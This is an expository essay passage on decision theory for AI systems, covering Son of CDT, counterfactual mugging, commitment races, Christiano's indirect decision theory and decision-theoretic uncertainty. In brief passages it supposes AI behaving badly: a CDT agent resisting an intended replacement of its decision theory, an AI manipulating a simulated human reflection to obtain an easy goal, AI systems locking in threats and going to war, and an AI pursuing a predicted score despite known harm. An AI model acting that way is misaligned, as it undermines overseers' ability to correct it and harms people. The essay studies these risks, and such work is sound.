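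The size of the world is a problem for every theory, and for human decision-makers as well. It counts most against UDT, but gives no reason to prefer either CDT or EDT to the other. It also means that a proof that an agent chooses optimally usually covers only the worlds its designers thought to include. If a builder had to choose today, CDT would be the easiest of the three to write down, since statisticians and economists already use its methods, but it would also be the easiest for an adversary to exploit.

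## Would an AI that starts with a flawed decision theory repair it?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an AI with a flawed decision theory would correct some of its mistakes but would judge every proposed correction by the theory it already has. They are answering an objection to their own research, that programmers don't need to understand decision theory better if the system can find and correct its systematic mistakes. Capable agents do have an incentive to improve how they decide, and choosing a decision procedure is a decision like any other, so a builder who installs CDT because it is easy to write down might hope that the AI will fix the flaws itself.

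Suppose a CDT agent knows that someone will copy it and have it play the earlier prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, it knows that both players will run its present code. If it leaves the code alone, both will defect and it will get $1,000, but if it rewrites the code to cooperate, it will get $1,000,000. CDT therefore recommends that the agent stop following CDT, so CDT is not self-recommending, a term that Soares and Fallenstein take from the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Christopher Meacham.

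Now suppose the agent misses this chance, and each copy gets another chance just before the game. The game and the preferences are the same as before, but neither copy takes the chance, because the copying has already happened and each treats the other's choice as beyond its influence.

### The Monday rewrite

Newcomb's problem shows where the limit of self-repair lies. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its code on Monday, and on Wednesday it will play against two predictors, each right 90 percent of the time. The first will examine the agent on Tuesday, but the second examined it on Sunday and has already filled the opaque box or left it empty.

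On Monday, the agent can still affect what the first predictor will find. Like the engineer who builds a one-boxing machine, it compares an expected $900,000 from taking one box with $101,000 from taking both, and rewrites itself to take one. But nothing it does on Monday can affect the second predictor's box, so it still expects to gain $1,000 by taking both boxes from that predictor. The agent therefore writes code that takes one box if the predictor examined the agent after Monday and both boxes if the predictor examined it before.

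The Sunday predictor may have worked out what the agent would do on Monday. If so, it probably foresaw the date in the code and left the box empty. The agent can understand this and still see no reason to write different code. It expects $900,000 + $101,000 = $1,001,000 from the two games. An agent that had always been a one-boxer would expect $1,800,000.

Decision theorists call the result *Son of CDT*. According to its entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, such an agent acts as if it controls things that correlate with its choices, as long as they are causally downstream of its creation. Any agents it builds keep the original date as their cutoff, so further self-improvement doesn't remove the weakness.

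Anyone who has the agent's original code can take advantage of this. Soares and Fallenstein adapt their story of the researcher who threatens a trading program with a market-crashing virus. She first copies the program's code, and the program can then rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She could tell from the original code if the program would make itself refuse to pay, and would then leave it alone. But a CDT program treats her conclusions about the old code as independent of what it does now. If it is sure that she will release the virus whether or not it rewrites itself, making itself refuse only increases its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it could be willing to pay $49 million to *avoid* the rewrite. It also would not protect itself by acting before the theft, because she would still be reasoning about a copy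 that starts from the original code.

What Son of CDT looks like depends on whom it will meet, because a CDT agent builds whichever successor it expects to cause the best results. If every future predictor will examine the successor afresh, an ordinary FDT agent would do as well as one with a date in its code. If someone is going to reward agents that choose alphabetically, the CDT agent might build an agent that does so. It prefers the dated code when the successor's payoffs depend only on what the successor chooses and some of the predictors have already made their predictions.

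### Counterfactual mugging

An EDT agent takes one box from both predictors, so it doesn't need this repair. It has a different problem, which appears when it learns something before it chooses. In *counterfactual mugging*, an honest and accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed on tails, and the predictor asks for the $100.

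Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing in return, so a CDT agent refuses. An EDT agent also refuses, because paying would only be evidence that it would have received $10,000 on heads, and it already knows the coin landed tails. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while refusing has an expected value of zero. Paying remains the better policy with an imperfect predictor, as long as its accuracy exceeds 50.5 percent.

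An EDT agent that considers the offer before the toss would therefore bind itself to pay, even if the predictor had already examined it, because binding itself is evidence that the predictor predicted it would pay. A CDT agent would bind itself only if the predictor had not yet examined it. So neither theory is self-recommending, but EDT and CDT agents would rewrite themselves differently.

In 2010, Meacham proposed a theory on which agents do what they would have bound themselves to do, whether or not they had the chance. He argued that we have a prima facie reason to favour one theory over another if we expect its followers generally to end up richer. Soares and Fallenstein note that his proposal resembles UDT, which also has agents follow the best policy without having to bind themselves first. But choosing policies does not fix every weakness of CDT. They point out that a version of CDT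 that did so would refuse to pay the ordinary virus blackmailer but would still pay the one who had copied its original code.

The table shows what each agent does on Wednesday. The rewritten agents changed their code on Monday, and the coin lands on Wednesday except in the last row.

| | CDT | Son of CDT | EDT | Rewritten EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, examined on Tuesday | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box | One box |
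| Newcomb's problem, examined on Sunday | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Mugging, examined on Tuesday | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Mugging, examined on Sunday | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Mugging, agent knew by Monday that the coin was tails | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The rewritten EDT agent also refuses the termite blackmailer, because before any letter arrives, a policy of paying is no evidence about termites and only adds to the agent's expected costs. But an EDT agent that has already read the letter on Monday, or has already seen the coin, won't change itself. An EDT agent's rewrite doesn't address what the agent had already learned, whereas a CDT agent's rewrite doesn't address what others had already learned about the agent. It is disputed whether the last row shows a flaw in EDT, since many people would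 also refuse to pay after seeing the coin land.

### Why the repairs need not converge

Neither rewritten agent has a reason to change itself further. The CDT agent calculates that taking one box from the Sunday predictor would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing, and the EDT agent calculates that paying after it has seen the coin land would waste $100. Greater intelligence would not help, because each calculation is correct by the agent's own theory.

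Mistaken beliefs about the physical world are easier to correct than a flawed decision theory. If an AI overestimates the strength of steel, its bridges will fall and it will learn from that. But a CDT agent that finds the Sunday predictor's box empty attributes this to a prediction it could not affect, and would choose the same way again. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes attitudes to decision theory as not self-correcting. He raises the possibility that the attitudes of people and AI systems today will affect how later systems handle conflicts, even if nobody deliberately locks those attitudes in.

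It is an open question how far apart the decision theories of different AI systems would end up. Some researchers think decision theories are like values, on which intelligent agents need not agree. Others compare them to the probabilities a Bayesian agent starts with. Agents that start with different probabilities don't always converge on the same beliefs, but they do within broad classes of starting probabilities, and most real minds might fall into the same class.

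The argument also assumes that an agent judges a rewrite by its expected utility under the agent's current theory. People usually change their minds about decision theory because an argument convinces them, and an AI might do the same. Wei Dai would ideally have an AI solve decision theory by doing good philosophy. He worries more about subtle philosophical errors than about the AI settling on Son of CDT. Yudkowsky objected to such plans in 2012, arguing that people who have no idea how to answer a philosophical question can't know that a program will answer it correctly.

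### Would an aligned CDT agent fail?

An imperfect repair might still be good enough. In a 2018 discussion with Yudkowsky, the researcher Michael Cohen said he was more than 99 percent confident that an aligned superintelligent CDT agent, meaning one with the goals people intended, would secure humanity's future. He accepted that it would soon stop being a CDT agent. But he would trust whatever it became, because it would have chosen to hand over power to that successor. (This assumes that an agent can tell whether a successor is trustworthy, which is a formal problem in its own right.)

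Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. Suppose the second player follows a logical decision theory, a family that includes FDT and UDT, and predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent will offer $9.99, because keeping a cent is better than getting nothing. Building a tougher successor won't help, because the other player has already predicted what kind of successor a CDT agent would build and resolved to refuse its offers below $9.99 too. The CDT agent treats that resolution as something its own choices can't affect. Its successor might therefore have the right goals and still lose almost all the gains from trade.

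Cohen doubted that the other player could define which agents count as the successors of a CDT agent. If the definition covers every agent created after a CDT agent existed, it covers everyone, since some human has probably followed CDT already. And if the other player would treat some kind of agent fairly, a CDT agent would build that kind. He also argued that an AI can secure humanity's future only if it can prevent serious rivals from arising, in which case nobody would be left to exploit it. Another participant pointed out that the successor might hide its origins.

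Yudkowsky's scenario requires an opponent that knows where the successor came from and is powerful enough to hold out for nearly everything. Cohen's reply about rivals works only if the AI has no equals when it arrives and will never deal with anyone beyond its reach. So Yudkowsky's answer is most worrying if developers build several very powerful AI systems around the same time.

Yudkowsky said people could plausibly get away with using a CDT agent for a first, limited task if it thought only about a narrow range of things close to it in space and time, was not superintelligent in every field and could not freely rewrite itself. But he thought they would need to understand logical decision theories to know which restrictions to impose. He compared this to a programmer choosing the simpler of two methods for sorting a list because it was easier to debug. He would trust that choice much more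 from a programmer who understood both methods than from one who knew only the simpler one.

### Commitments made too early

An AI that is free to repair itself can also commit itself too soon. In counterfactual mugging, an agent benefits from binding itself before the coin lands, but a CDT agent must also do so before the predictor examines it. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that such incentives can push agents into a race to make commitments. His argument concerns agents that choose solely by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. These agents will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and will give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

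In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. But if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. An agent commits "first" if it does so before learning of the other's commitment, even if it acts later by the clock. The agents would be better off if they all thought for longer, but each gains by committing while it still knows little.

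Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit early to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives. They meet years later and go to war. To see how reasonable rules can clash, suppose two AI systems must divide 100 units of a resource and one of them has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received. The system that can use everything gets about 67, and the other gets about 33. If each has committed to the rule that favours it, they demand 67 and 50, a total of 117 units when only 100 are available.

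One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI can by altering its code. Some AI systems may also have less reason to fear retaliation. He isn't certain that the problem is big, but he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and says he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything.

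Proposed solutions have also run into difficulties. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally claimed that a superintelligence could resist an opponent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the opponent. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the scheme might stop a small clash between commitments from escalating into disaster.

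### Leaving room for later insight

Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, using whatever probabilities the agent has at the time. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates the danger with a repeated counterfactual mugging. A week after taking the agent's $100, the predictor returns and asks for another $100 over the same coin toss. The agent still uses its original probabilities, which make heads and tails equally likely, so it pays again even though it knows the coin landed on tails. If the predictor came every week, the agent would lose $5,200 in a year.

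An agent may also commit to a plan before it has thought of an important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes that when the agent later thinks of that possibility, it should work out what probability it ought to have assigned to it at the start, then switch to the plan that would have been best given that probability.

In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first but foresees how she will respond. She loses nothing if he swerves and she drives on, 1 if he drives on and she swerves, and 10 if they crash. She commits to driving on whatever he does, since an ordinary predictor will foresee this and swerve. But he drives on, and it now occurs to her that he might be a crazy predictor, who drives on no matter what. If she should have given this possibility a probability of p, her original plan had an expected loss of 10p.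 A plan to swerve whenever he drives on would have lost her 1. So if p is above 1/10, she should now swerve.

But an ordinary predictor can foresee this too, and deliberately drive on so that Alice thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the plan that is best according to its improved understanding and also be safe from opponents who exploit its learning. They prefer that the agent follow the best plan, and accept that it will sometimes be exploitable. They also leave open how the agent should choose the revised probabilities, so the proposal still depends on a judgement that the agent could get wrong.

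It may be easier to make clashes less harmful than to prevent them. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. They could instead promise to back down if their demands clash, but each may fear that this would encourage the other to demand more. He therefore recommends *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two agents who disagree about what is fair could keep their demands but agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

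Each agent must still be willing to take part, and it might worry that the other will demand more once conflict is less damaging. Finding such an agreement can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) studied several kinds of commitment in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* and found efficient methods for deciding whether a safe improvement exists in some cases. In others they proved the problem NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large example.

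People can rule out these agreements by accident. One kind of safe improvement gives an AI a *surrogate goal*, something extra to care about so that opponents will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, which seems a sensible precaution. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have prevented this if they had thought beforehand to allow an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

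## Can the choice be left to what humans would conclude after long reflection?

An AI that must wait for human approval is stuck once nobody is left to give it. Instructing the AI to do what people *would* approve after enough thought avoids this problem, because what they would approve does not depend on whether anyone is still alive. In *Indirect decision theory*, a March 2015 essay hosted on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that such an instruction could also spare people from choosing a decision theory. The AI would act on its best guess about how people would judge each action after *idealised reflection*, a hypothetical process in which they think about a question for as long and as well as they wish.

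### Indirect normativity

The idea comes from work on what an AI should value. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the term in its title as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Supporters argue that today's moral beliefs probably contain serious mistakes, as those of earlier centuries did, and that a powerful AI with a fixed moral code would preserve those mistakes. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* describes it as having the AI work out what humanity would prefer if people were much more intelligent, knew more and had more time to reflect.

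Values are only one of the things that builders must supply. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists four:

- *goal content*, or what the AI should pursue
- *decision theory*
- *epistemology*, which covers the AI's starting probabilities and its other assumptions about the world
- *ratification*, or whether people review the AI's plans before it carries them out

Bostrom thinks people have a better chance of writing down a decision theory directly than of writing down their values. But he notes that many of the problems with the popular theories were discovered only recently, so there may be others no one has found yet. He also thinks mistakes in decision theory are harder to recover from than mistakes in epistemology, because an AI with a bad enough decision theory may see no reason to change it.

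Bostrom therefore considers telling the AI to use whichever decision theory people would have wanted it to use if they had thought about it long and hard, which he calls D. But the AI has to make decisions before it knows what D is, including how to look for it, so it needs an interim theory, D′. D′ could be a mixture of the theories that might be D, weighted by their probabilities, but nobody knows how to define such a mixture in general. The AI might also do something irreversible during the search, such as permanently rewriting itself to follow a flawed theory. To reduce this risk, Bostrom suggests a simple, dependable D′ that ignores esoteric considerations, even ones that may be legitimate, and replaces itself with D once certain conditions hold.

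If the simple theory were CDT, the AI's designers could not leave that replacement to the AI's judgement, because the AI would prefer to become Son of CDT. The switch would have to be automatic, and the AI would have to be unable or unwilling to prevent it.

### Christiano's first attempt

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a process of reflection exactly. To his knowledge, the result was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling an AI.

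He summarised the idea in *Formalizing value extrapolation*. The definition places an emulated human brain in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, which in the formal version include a computer with unlimited memory and time. The emulated person can think for as long as necessary, create colleagues, and use the computer to simulate anything, including worlds like ours. At the end, the person outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as large as possible. The AI's behaviour can affect the number because the person may simulate the AI and reward what it does.

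The AI doesn't have to run this process, which would be impossible. People can't run it either, but they can be fairly confident that the person inside would not end up favouring torture. An AI that reasons as well as they do could reach the same conclusion and avoid torture from the start. Christiano proposed this because he wanted people threatened by a catastrophe to work on staying alive and leave the philosophy to someone under less time pressure.

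It was unclear whether the AI's builders could leave decision theory to that person too. A participant in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* argued that the person inside could do philosophy that nobody yet understands, but that the builders must understand from the start how the AI will *use* the answer, because it will pursue that answer forever; the participant identified this as the decision theory part of the problem. Christiano replied that the person inside could use the number to control the AI's behaviour in detail, for example by encouraging it to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

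### From scoring worlds to scoring actions

The 2015 essay tries to remove the problem at an earlier step. Christiano supposes that some utility function describes his preferences, even though he can't write it down, and defines it by reflection:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

He would like a powerful AI to take the action a with the highest E[U(w) | do(a)]. But he has not said how probable each world is or what "| do(a)" means, and his use of that notation does not commit him to causal decision theory.

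Defining U does not settle the disagreement between CDT and EDT in Newcomb's problem. Both theories rank $1,000,000 above $1,000, but they weight the possible worlds differently when evaluating each choice. People could therefore reflect for centuries on how good each world is without helping the AI decide how many boxes to take.

Christiano then has people reflect on actions instead:

U′(a) = how good I would judge the action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

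The AI takes the action with the highest E[U′(a)]. To score "take one box", the reflecting person must decide how likely the box is to be full and whether to count the choice as evidence about that. Someone who accepted EDT after reflection might score one box at 900,000 and two boxes at 101,000. Someone who accepted CDT would score two boxes 1,000 higher than one. The AI's builders do not have to say who is right, because the AI only has to estimate the scores.

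Christiano admits that this feels like a bit of a cheat, but he thinks the feeling is an illusion because two different problems are involved. Any successful AI will have to reason about quantities like E[U(w) | do(a)], and redefining the goal does not make that easier. But it might avoid the danger of committing to one philosophical account of the quantity. Similarly, if a contract requires "a fair price, as an independent valuer would set it", both parties still have to estimate the price, but they don't have to define fairness.

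He also argues that U′ is no harder to define than U and may be easier. Worlds are vast, and people might have to change a great deal before they could judge one, whereas actions are "close to home". And if a program can calculate E[U(w) | do(a)], whatever that turns out to mean, it can probably calculate E[U′(a)] as well.

This differs from asking the AI to find D, because the reflecting person could score each action on its merits without arriving at a general theory, and the AI would still have something to predict. The AI's changes to its own code are actions too, so they can be scored the same way. A CDT agent judges a rewrite of its code by CDT, while an AI guided by U′ would predict how people would score the rewrite after reflection, and they might see problems that the CDT agent misses.

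The AI still needs some probabilities of its own. The reflecting person decides how probable each world is, but the "E" in E[U′(a)] is an average over what that person might conclude, and the AI must supply the probabilities of those conclusions. If its starting assumptions are badly wrong, it will guess badly about what the person would conclude.

### Acting before the verdict is known

Christiano expects an AI that is unsure what humans would conclude to behave sensibly because it takes its uncertainty into account. Suppose an AI has received a threat. It could permanently rewrite itself so that it can never give in to any threat or, more cautiously, refuse this threat and leave its code alone. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that people would favour the permanent change after reflection, and a 40 percent chance that they would consider it a disaster.

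| | Reflection favours the change (60%) | Reflection condemns it (40%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bold act** | +100 | −200 | −20 |
| **Cautious act** | +40 | +40 | +40 |

The bold act's expected score is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so the AI chooses the cautious act. If it had followed the more likely verdict, it would have rewritten itself. With these scores, it makes the change only if it is more than 80 percent sure that people would favour it.

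The AI also has a reason to find out more before acting. If it could learn the verdict first, it would act boldly 60 percent of the time and cautiously the rest, for an expected score of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. That is 36 points better than acting cautiously now, so it should be willing to give up as much as 36 points to learn the verdict. Asking people what they think, or waiting while they study the question, would often be worth the delay.

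This caution depends on the AI having the right amount of doubt. If it were wrongly 90 percent sure that people would favour the change, the bold act would score 70 and the AI would rewrite itself. The caution also depends on the +100 and the −200 being on a common scale, even though they come from two different imagined conclusions. Any rule for acting under uncertainty between theories faces this difficulty.

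An opponent may not give the AI time to learn more. In *An argument against indirect normativity*, a critic of Christiano's approach says that a distant attacker could use blackmail to take control of an AI whose designers had not planned for it. But the critic adds that the same risk applies to any AI that ends up with a logical decision theory, and to CDT systems that meet opponents who can make credible commitments. Vulnerability to blackmail is therefore not a reason to specify a decision theory directly rather than indirectly. An AI guided by U′ would give in only if it expected people to score giving in higher than refusing, and people who had thought about blackmail for long enough might well not score it higher.

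### How wise the reflection must be

Judging an action usually requires knowing what it will lead to, so under U′ the reflecting person needs more than good values. Christiano replies that the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI. If people would approve of an action because of a consequence the AI can't foresee, and the AI can't predict their approval either, the consequence doesn't affect what the AI does.

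If the AI is wiser than the reflecting person, however, it can do harm. Suppose it knows that a new pesticide will ruin the soil in 30 years and that the person would never discover this. It predicts a high score and spreads the pesticide. It is following its instructions, because its goal was the predicted score. The reflecting person therefore has to understand as much as the AI does, which is demanding if the AI is superintelligent. Since the reflection is hypothetical, designers can allow the person unlimited time and computing power, but these help only if the person uses them well.

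Christiano thinks people who would trust a process of reflection with the entire future should find it much easier to trust one to work out the consequences of actions today. This is a good reply to anyone who already accepts U, but the effects of an action may not always be limited to the near future. To score an action that will shape the next thousand years, the reflecting person must judge the world it leads to. That requires everything U required, and the person must also predict the consequences. The score could also depend on what that person knows about the AI's situation, as it can when a living overseer scores an AI's actions.

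### When the action is evidence about the verdict

Christiano's formula uses the same probabilities for the verdict whichever action the AI is considering, just as a CDT agent uses the same probabilities for the contents of the opaque box whichever choice it is considering. The AI's action cannot cause the verdict, and the agent's choice cannot cause the contents of the box. But the AI's action might be *evidence* about the verdict, in which case a defender of EDT would use E[U′(a) | a] instead.

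EDT's method and Christiano's formula can give different answers. Suppose the AI reasons much as people do, so that if it chose the bold act, it would become 90 percent sure that they would favour it too. By EDT's method, the bold act scores 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, which beats the alternative's 40. By Christiano's formula, it scores −20. The builders wanted to avoid choosing between CDT and EDT, but their formula treats the verdict the way CDT does.

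Christiano's essay does not discuss this case. One reply would adapt the tickle defence. An AI that has examined its reasons for favouring the bold act has already counted them as evidence about what people would think, so acting on them gives it no further evidence. This reply would work for many ordinary decisions. The dispute that remains is much smaller than the original one, because the reflection still decides how to treat predictors, copies and blackmailers.

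The reply works less well if the reflecting person simulates the AI, since the verdict may then depend on what the AI would do. A participant in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* worried that the AI would exploit this by choosing its behaviour so that the person inside produced an easily achieved goal. The participant came to see this problem as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Someone replied that the process should take no input from the AI and should not run a copy of it. But Christiano expected the people inside to let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that was how they would control it.

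U′ makes it easier to keep the AI out of the reflection, because the reflecting person scores every action on a list and never needs to know which one the AI chose. This doesn't help if an action's score depends on how the AI thinks, as it would if the action were to cooperate with a copy of the AI.

### Predicting a long reflection

An AI can't predict a century of human thought by simulating a brain atom by atom, so it needs a shortcut. To predict someone's answer to a hard mathematical question, a program may have to break the question into parts and decide which are worth working on, as the person would. Recognising patterns might be enough to predict what someone will say after a minute of thought, but probably not after two weeks. To predict long deliberation, a program may therefore need to be about as good at planning its thoughts as the person it predicts.

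Leaving the choice to human reflection looks circular. People want the AI to predict what they would conclude so that they don't have to specify how it should make decisions, but it must already make good decisions to predict their conclusions. If it predicts people by inferring what they want and planning how to get it, any flaw in its own decision theory could distort the prediction, especially when those people are thinking about decision theory.

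Christiano accepts that an AI must be able to plan. He claims that calculating E[U′(a)] is no more complicated than calculating E[U(w) | do(a)], which a successful AI would have to approximate anyway. People also may not need to understand planning to build a program that can plan. A program can learn to forecast the weather from data without a hand-written theory of clouds, and it might similarly learn to predict people who plan. If it was wrong about which decision theory they followed, some of its predictions would fail, and further training could correct the error.

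But training can correct only the predictions that somebody can check, and nobody can check what a person would conclude about Newcomb's problem after thinking about it for a thousand years. A program could predict people's answers after an hour very accurately and still be badly wrong about their answers after a thousand years, without anyone noticing.

An AI might also fail to see what the definition of the reflection implies, even when people can. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a participant imagined replacing the brain scans in Christiano's formal definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the scans but practically impossible to reverse. The definition could still identify the same brain by trying every possible set of scans until one matched the code. People who knew where the code came from could say that the person scanned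 would probably condemn torture, but an AI that had only the definition could not. The participant concluded that it isn't safe to assume that an AI can follow all the reasoning people can.

Christiano had suggested that the AI could borrow people's understanding of each other, or simply ask them. The participant doubted this, because nobody could define "torture" formally enough to answer the AI's questions. That doubt is weaker now, since language models can discuss torture in plain English without a formal definition. The hash still illustrates the difference between specifying an answer and giving an AI the means to find it.

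### Whose reflection, and in what conditions

The definition of U′ uses the word "I", and Christiano leaves the details of the reflection open. Participants in the 2012 discussion pointed out several ways the details could change the result. One suggested that a person locked up for life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure someone of cancer, might eventually give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person in his proposal would have unlimited computing power and would probably start by creating a very pleasant environment and a community to work with.

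The same participant answered that this freedom created other problems. Each early choice about the environment would influence later ones, so small differences at the start could lead to very different conclusions. Someone who could create any pleasure might also put off the question forever. Christiano agreed that the person's values could change in unintended ways. For example, someone who discovered that they were in a hypothetical situation would probably change their mind about how much people in such situations matter. Even a programming mistake could be catastrophic if it sent the computer into an endless loop before the person gave an answer.

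Reflection among other people has different risks. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* suggests that people's fundamental norms leave much of their moral outlook undetermined, and that their surroundings, especially contests for status, do a lot to shape that part. Some of those contests may give people a reason to protect their present views from further reflection. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* warns that even if humanity's reflection led to a coherent set of values, people today might find them alien or undesirable.

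People might never agree about decision theory, however long they reflect. Yudkowsky and Schwarz have thought carefully about whether to pay a blackmailer, and they disagree. A thousand more years of thought might lead them to agree, or might only give each better arguments for his present view. No experiment can show who is right, and long thought has not reliably produced agreement in politics or religion either.

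Coherent extrapolated volition handles disagreements about values by having the AI act only where people's considered wishes largely agree and otherwise leave the matter alone. The AI can't stay out of many of the choices that divide decision theorists. If it receives a blackmail letter and does nothing, for example, it has refused to pay. It would also need a rule for combining the scores of people who had reflected and still disagreed, and its builders would have to choose that rule or leave it to yet another process.

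One partial remedy is to have people reflect in stages. They could spend the first stage deciding how to organise the next, and put off questions they weren't ready to answer. This gives them a chance to correct mistakes they can recognise, but someone convinced that taking both boxes is rational may not see anything to correct.

### How capable systems will work inside

The argument for U′ compares two calculations, but Christiano doubts that a superintelligent AI would do either one for every possible action and then pick the best. It would also have to think about how to think, and he finds it hard to predict what a successful system will look like.

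Christiano worries that the parts of a capable AI might need a shared aim. "Maximise E[U(w)]" could be a very useful principle for organising a system, because information gathering and planning could both be evaluated by whether they helped to bring about good worlds. U′ scores each action of the whole AI, and it is less obvious how that score would guide the parts. For instance, it may be unclear whether spending another second on a line of thought counts as an action for the reflecting person to score. If good systems must be organised around E[U(w)], Christiano isn't sure that maximising E[U′(a)] would be a satisfactory substitute. The builders might then have to decide what "| do(a)" means after all.

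Christiano thinks that a better understanding of decision theory might help explain how an AI made of rules of thumb and smaller goal-directed parts comes to pursue a goal as a whole. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory before such systems exist, though he thinks the case for doing so is weaker and subtler than people often assume. He ends the essay still unconvinced that people can't delegate decision theory to an AI.

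## How should an AI act while it is unsure which decision theory is right?

An AI that is waiting for people to decide which decision theory is right, or still working that out itself, has to act in the meantime. If it meets Newcomb's predictor, it must take one box or two. Christiano expects such an AI to behave sensibly because it takes its uncertainty into account, but there are several ways to do that, and they can lead to different choices. Philosophers call uncertainty about which rule for choosing is correct *decision-theoretic uncertainty*. An agent can have it even when it knows everything about the boxes and the predictor's record.

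### Follow one theory, weight them all, or let them bargain

The simplest policy is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be correct, which philosophers call *My Favourite Theory*. An agent following it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem whether it is 51 or 99 percent confident in CDT. The policy doesn't require comparing stakes across theories, but it ignores how much the agent could lose if its favourite is wrong.

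The main alternative is to weight the theories. *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016), by the philosopher William MacAskill, explores what follows if agents should take this kind of uncertainty into account, and his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), gives a rule for doing so. For each action, the agent multiplies the action's value under each theory by its *credence*, the probability the agent assigns to that theory being correct, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

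With a predictor that is 90 percent accurate, EDT puts one box $799,000 ahead, while CDT puts two boxes $1,000 ahead. If p is the agent's credence in EDT and the rest goes to CDT, one box wins when

p × $799,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000

which means when p is greater than 1,000/800,000, or 1 in 800. An agent that is 99.8 percent confident in CDT therefore takes one box.

An agent could also use a model that Bostrom proposed, in which it imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The agent then does what the delegates would agree on after bargaining. Delegates can give way on choices that matter little to them in return for support on choices that matter a lot. In the discussion of *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, which MacAskill posted in 2013 as wdmacaskill, Yudkowsky asked how weighting differs from a parliament. MacAskill answered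 that a parliament is unnecessary here, because values under EDT and CDT are easy to compare directly.

### The case for hedging

MacAskill uses two cases to argue for weighting. In both, the opaque box is empty unless the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. In the first case, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box, if filled, holds a wish that would save a million children. In the second, the transparent box holds such a wish, and the opaque box, if filled, holds another wish and a stick of gum. EDT recommends taking one box in both cases, and CDT recommends taking two. MacAskill thinks the agent should take one box in the first case and two in the second, because the other choice in each case risks a million lives for a stick of gum.

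Suppose the agent faces both cases at once. An EDT agent takes only the two opaque boxes, and a CDT agent takes all four. MacAskill would leave the box with the visible gum and take the other three. This is only one stick of gum worse than the best option under either theory. My Favourite Theory cannot recommend it, because neither theory ranks it first. Delegates in a parliament would probably agree to it, since each side gives up some gum to protect a million lives.

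Yudkowsky suspected that these intuitions come from doubts about the set-up, since nobody can imagine being certain that a predictor is perfect. MacAskill replied that he would feel the same if ten thousand lives replaced the gum. But a small doubt about the predictor could still explain his reaction, because with that change EDT itself recommends taking both boxes in the second case unless the predictor is more than about 99.5 percent accurate.

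MacAskill also uses weighting to explain why people's intuitions seem to switch between theories. Most people agree with CDT that someone with the smoking lesion may as well smoke. In another case, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is almost certain that he isn't one, but fairly confident that only a psychopath would press it. CDT recommends pressing, but most people think he shouldn't. MacAskill estimates that the stakes are about 10 times as high under EDT as under CDT in the smoking case, and more than 99 times as high in the button case. Someone with a 5 percent credence in EDT who weights the theories would therefore smoke but not press the button. MacAskill concludes that such intuitions support only a small credence in EDT, and he counts this in CDT's favour.

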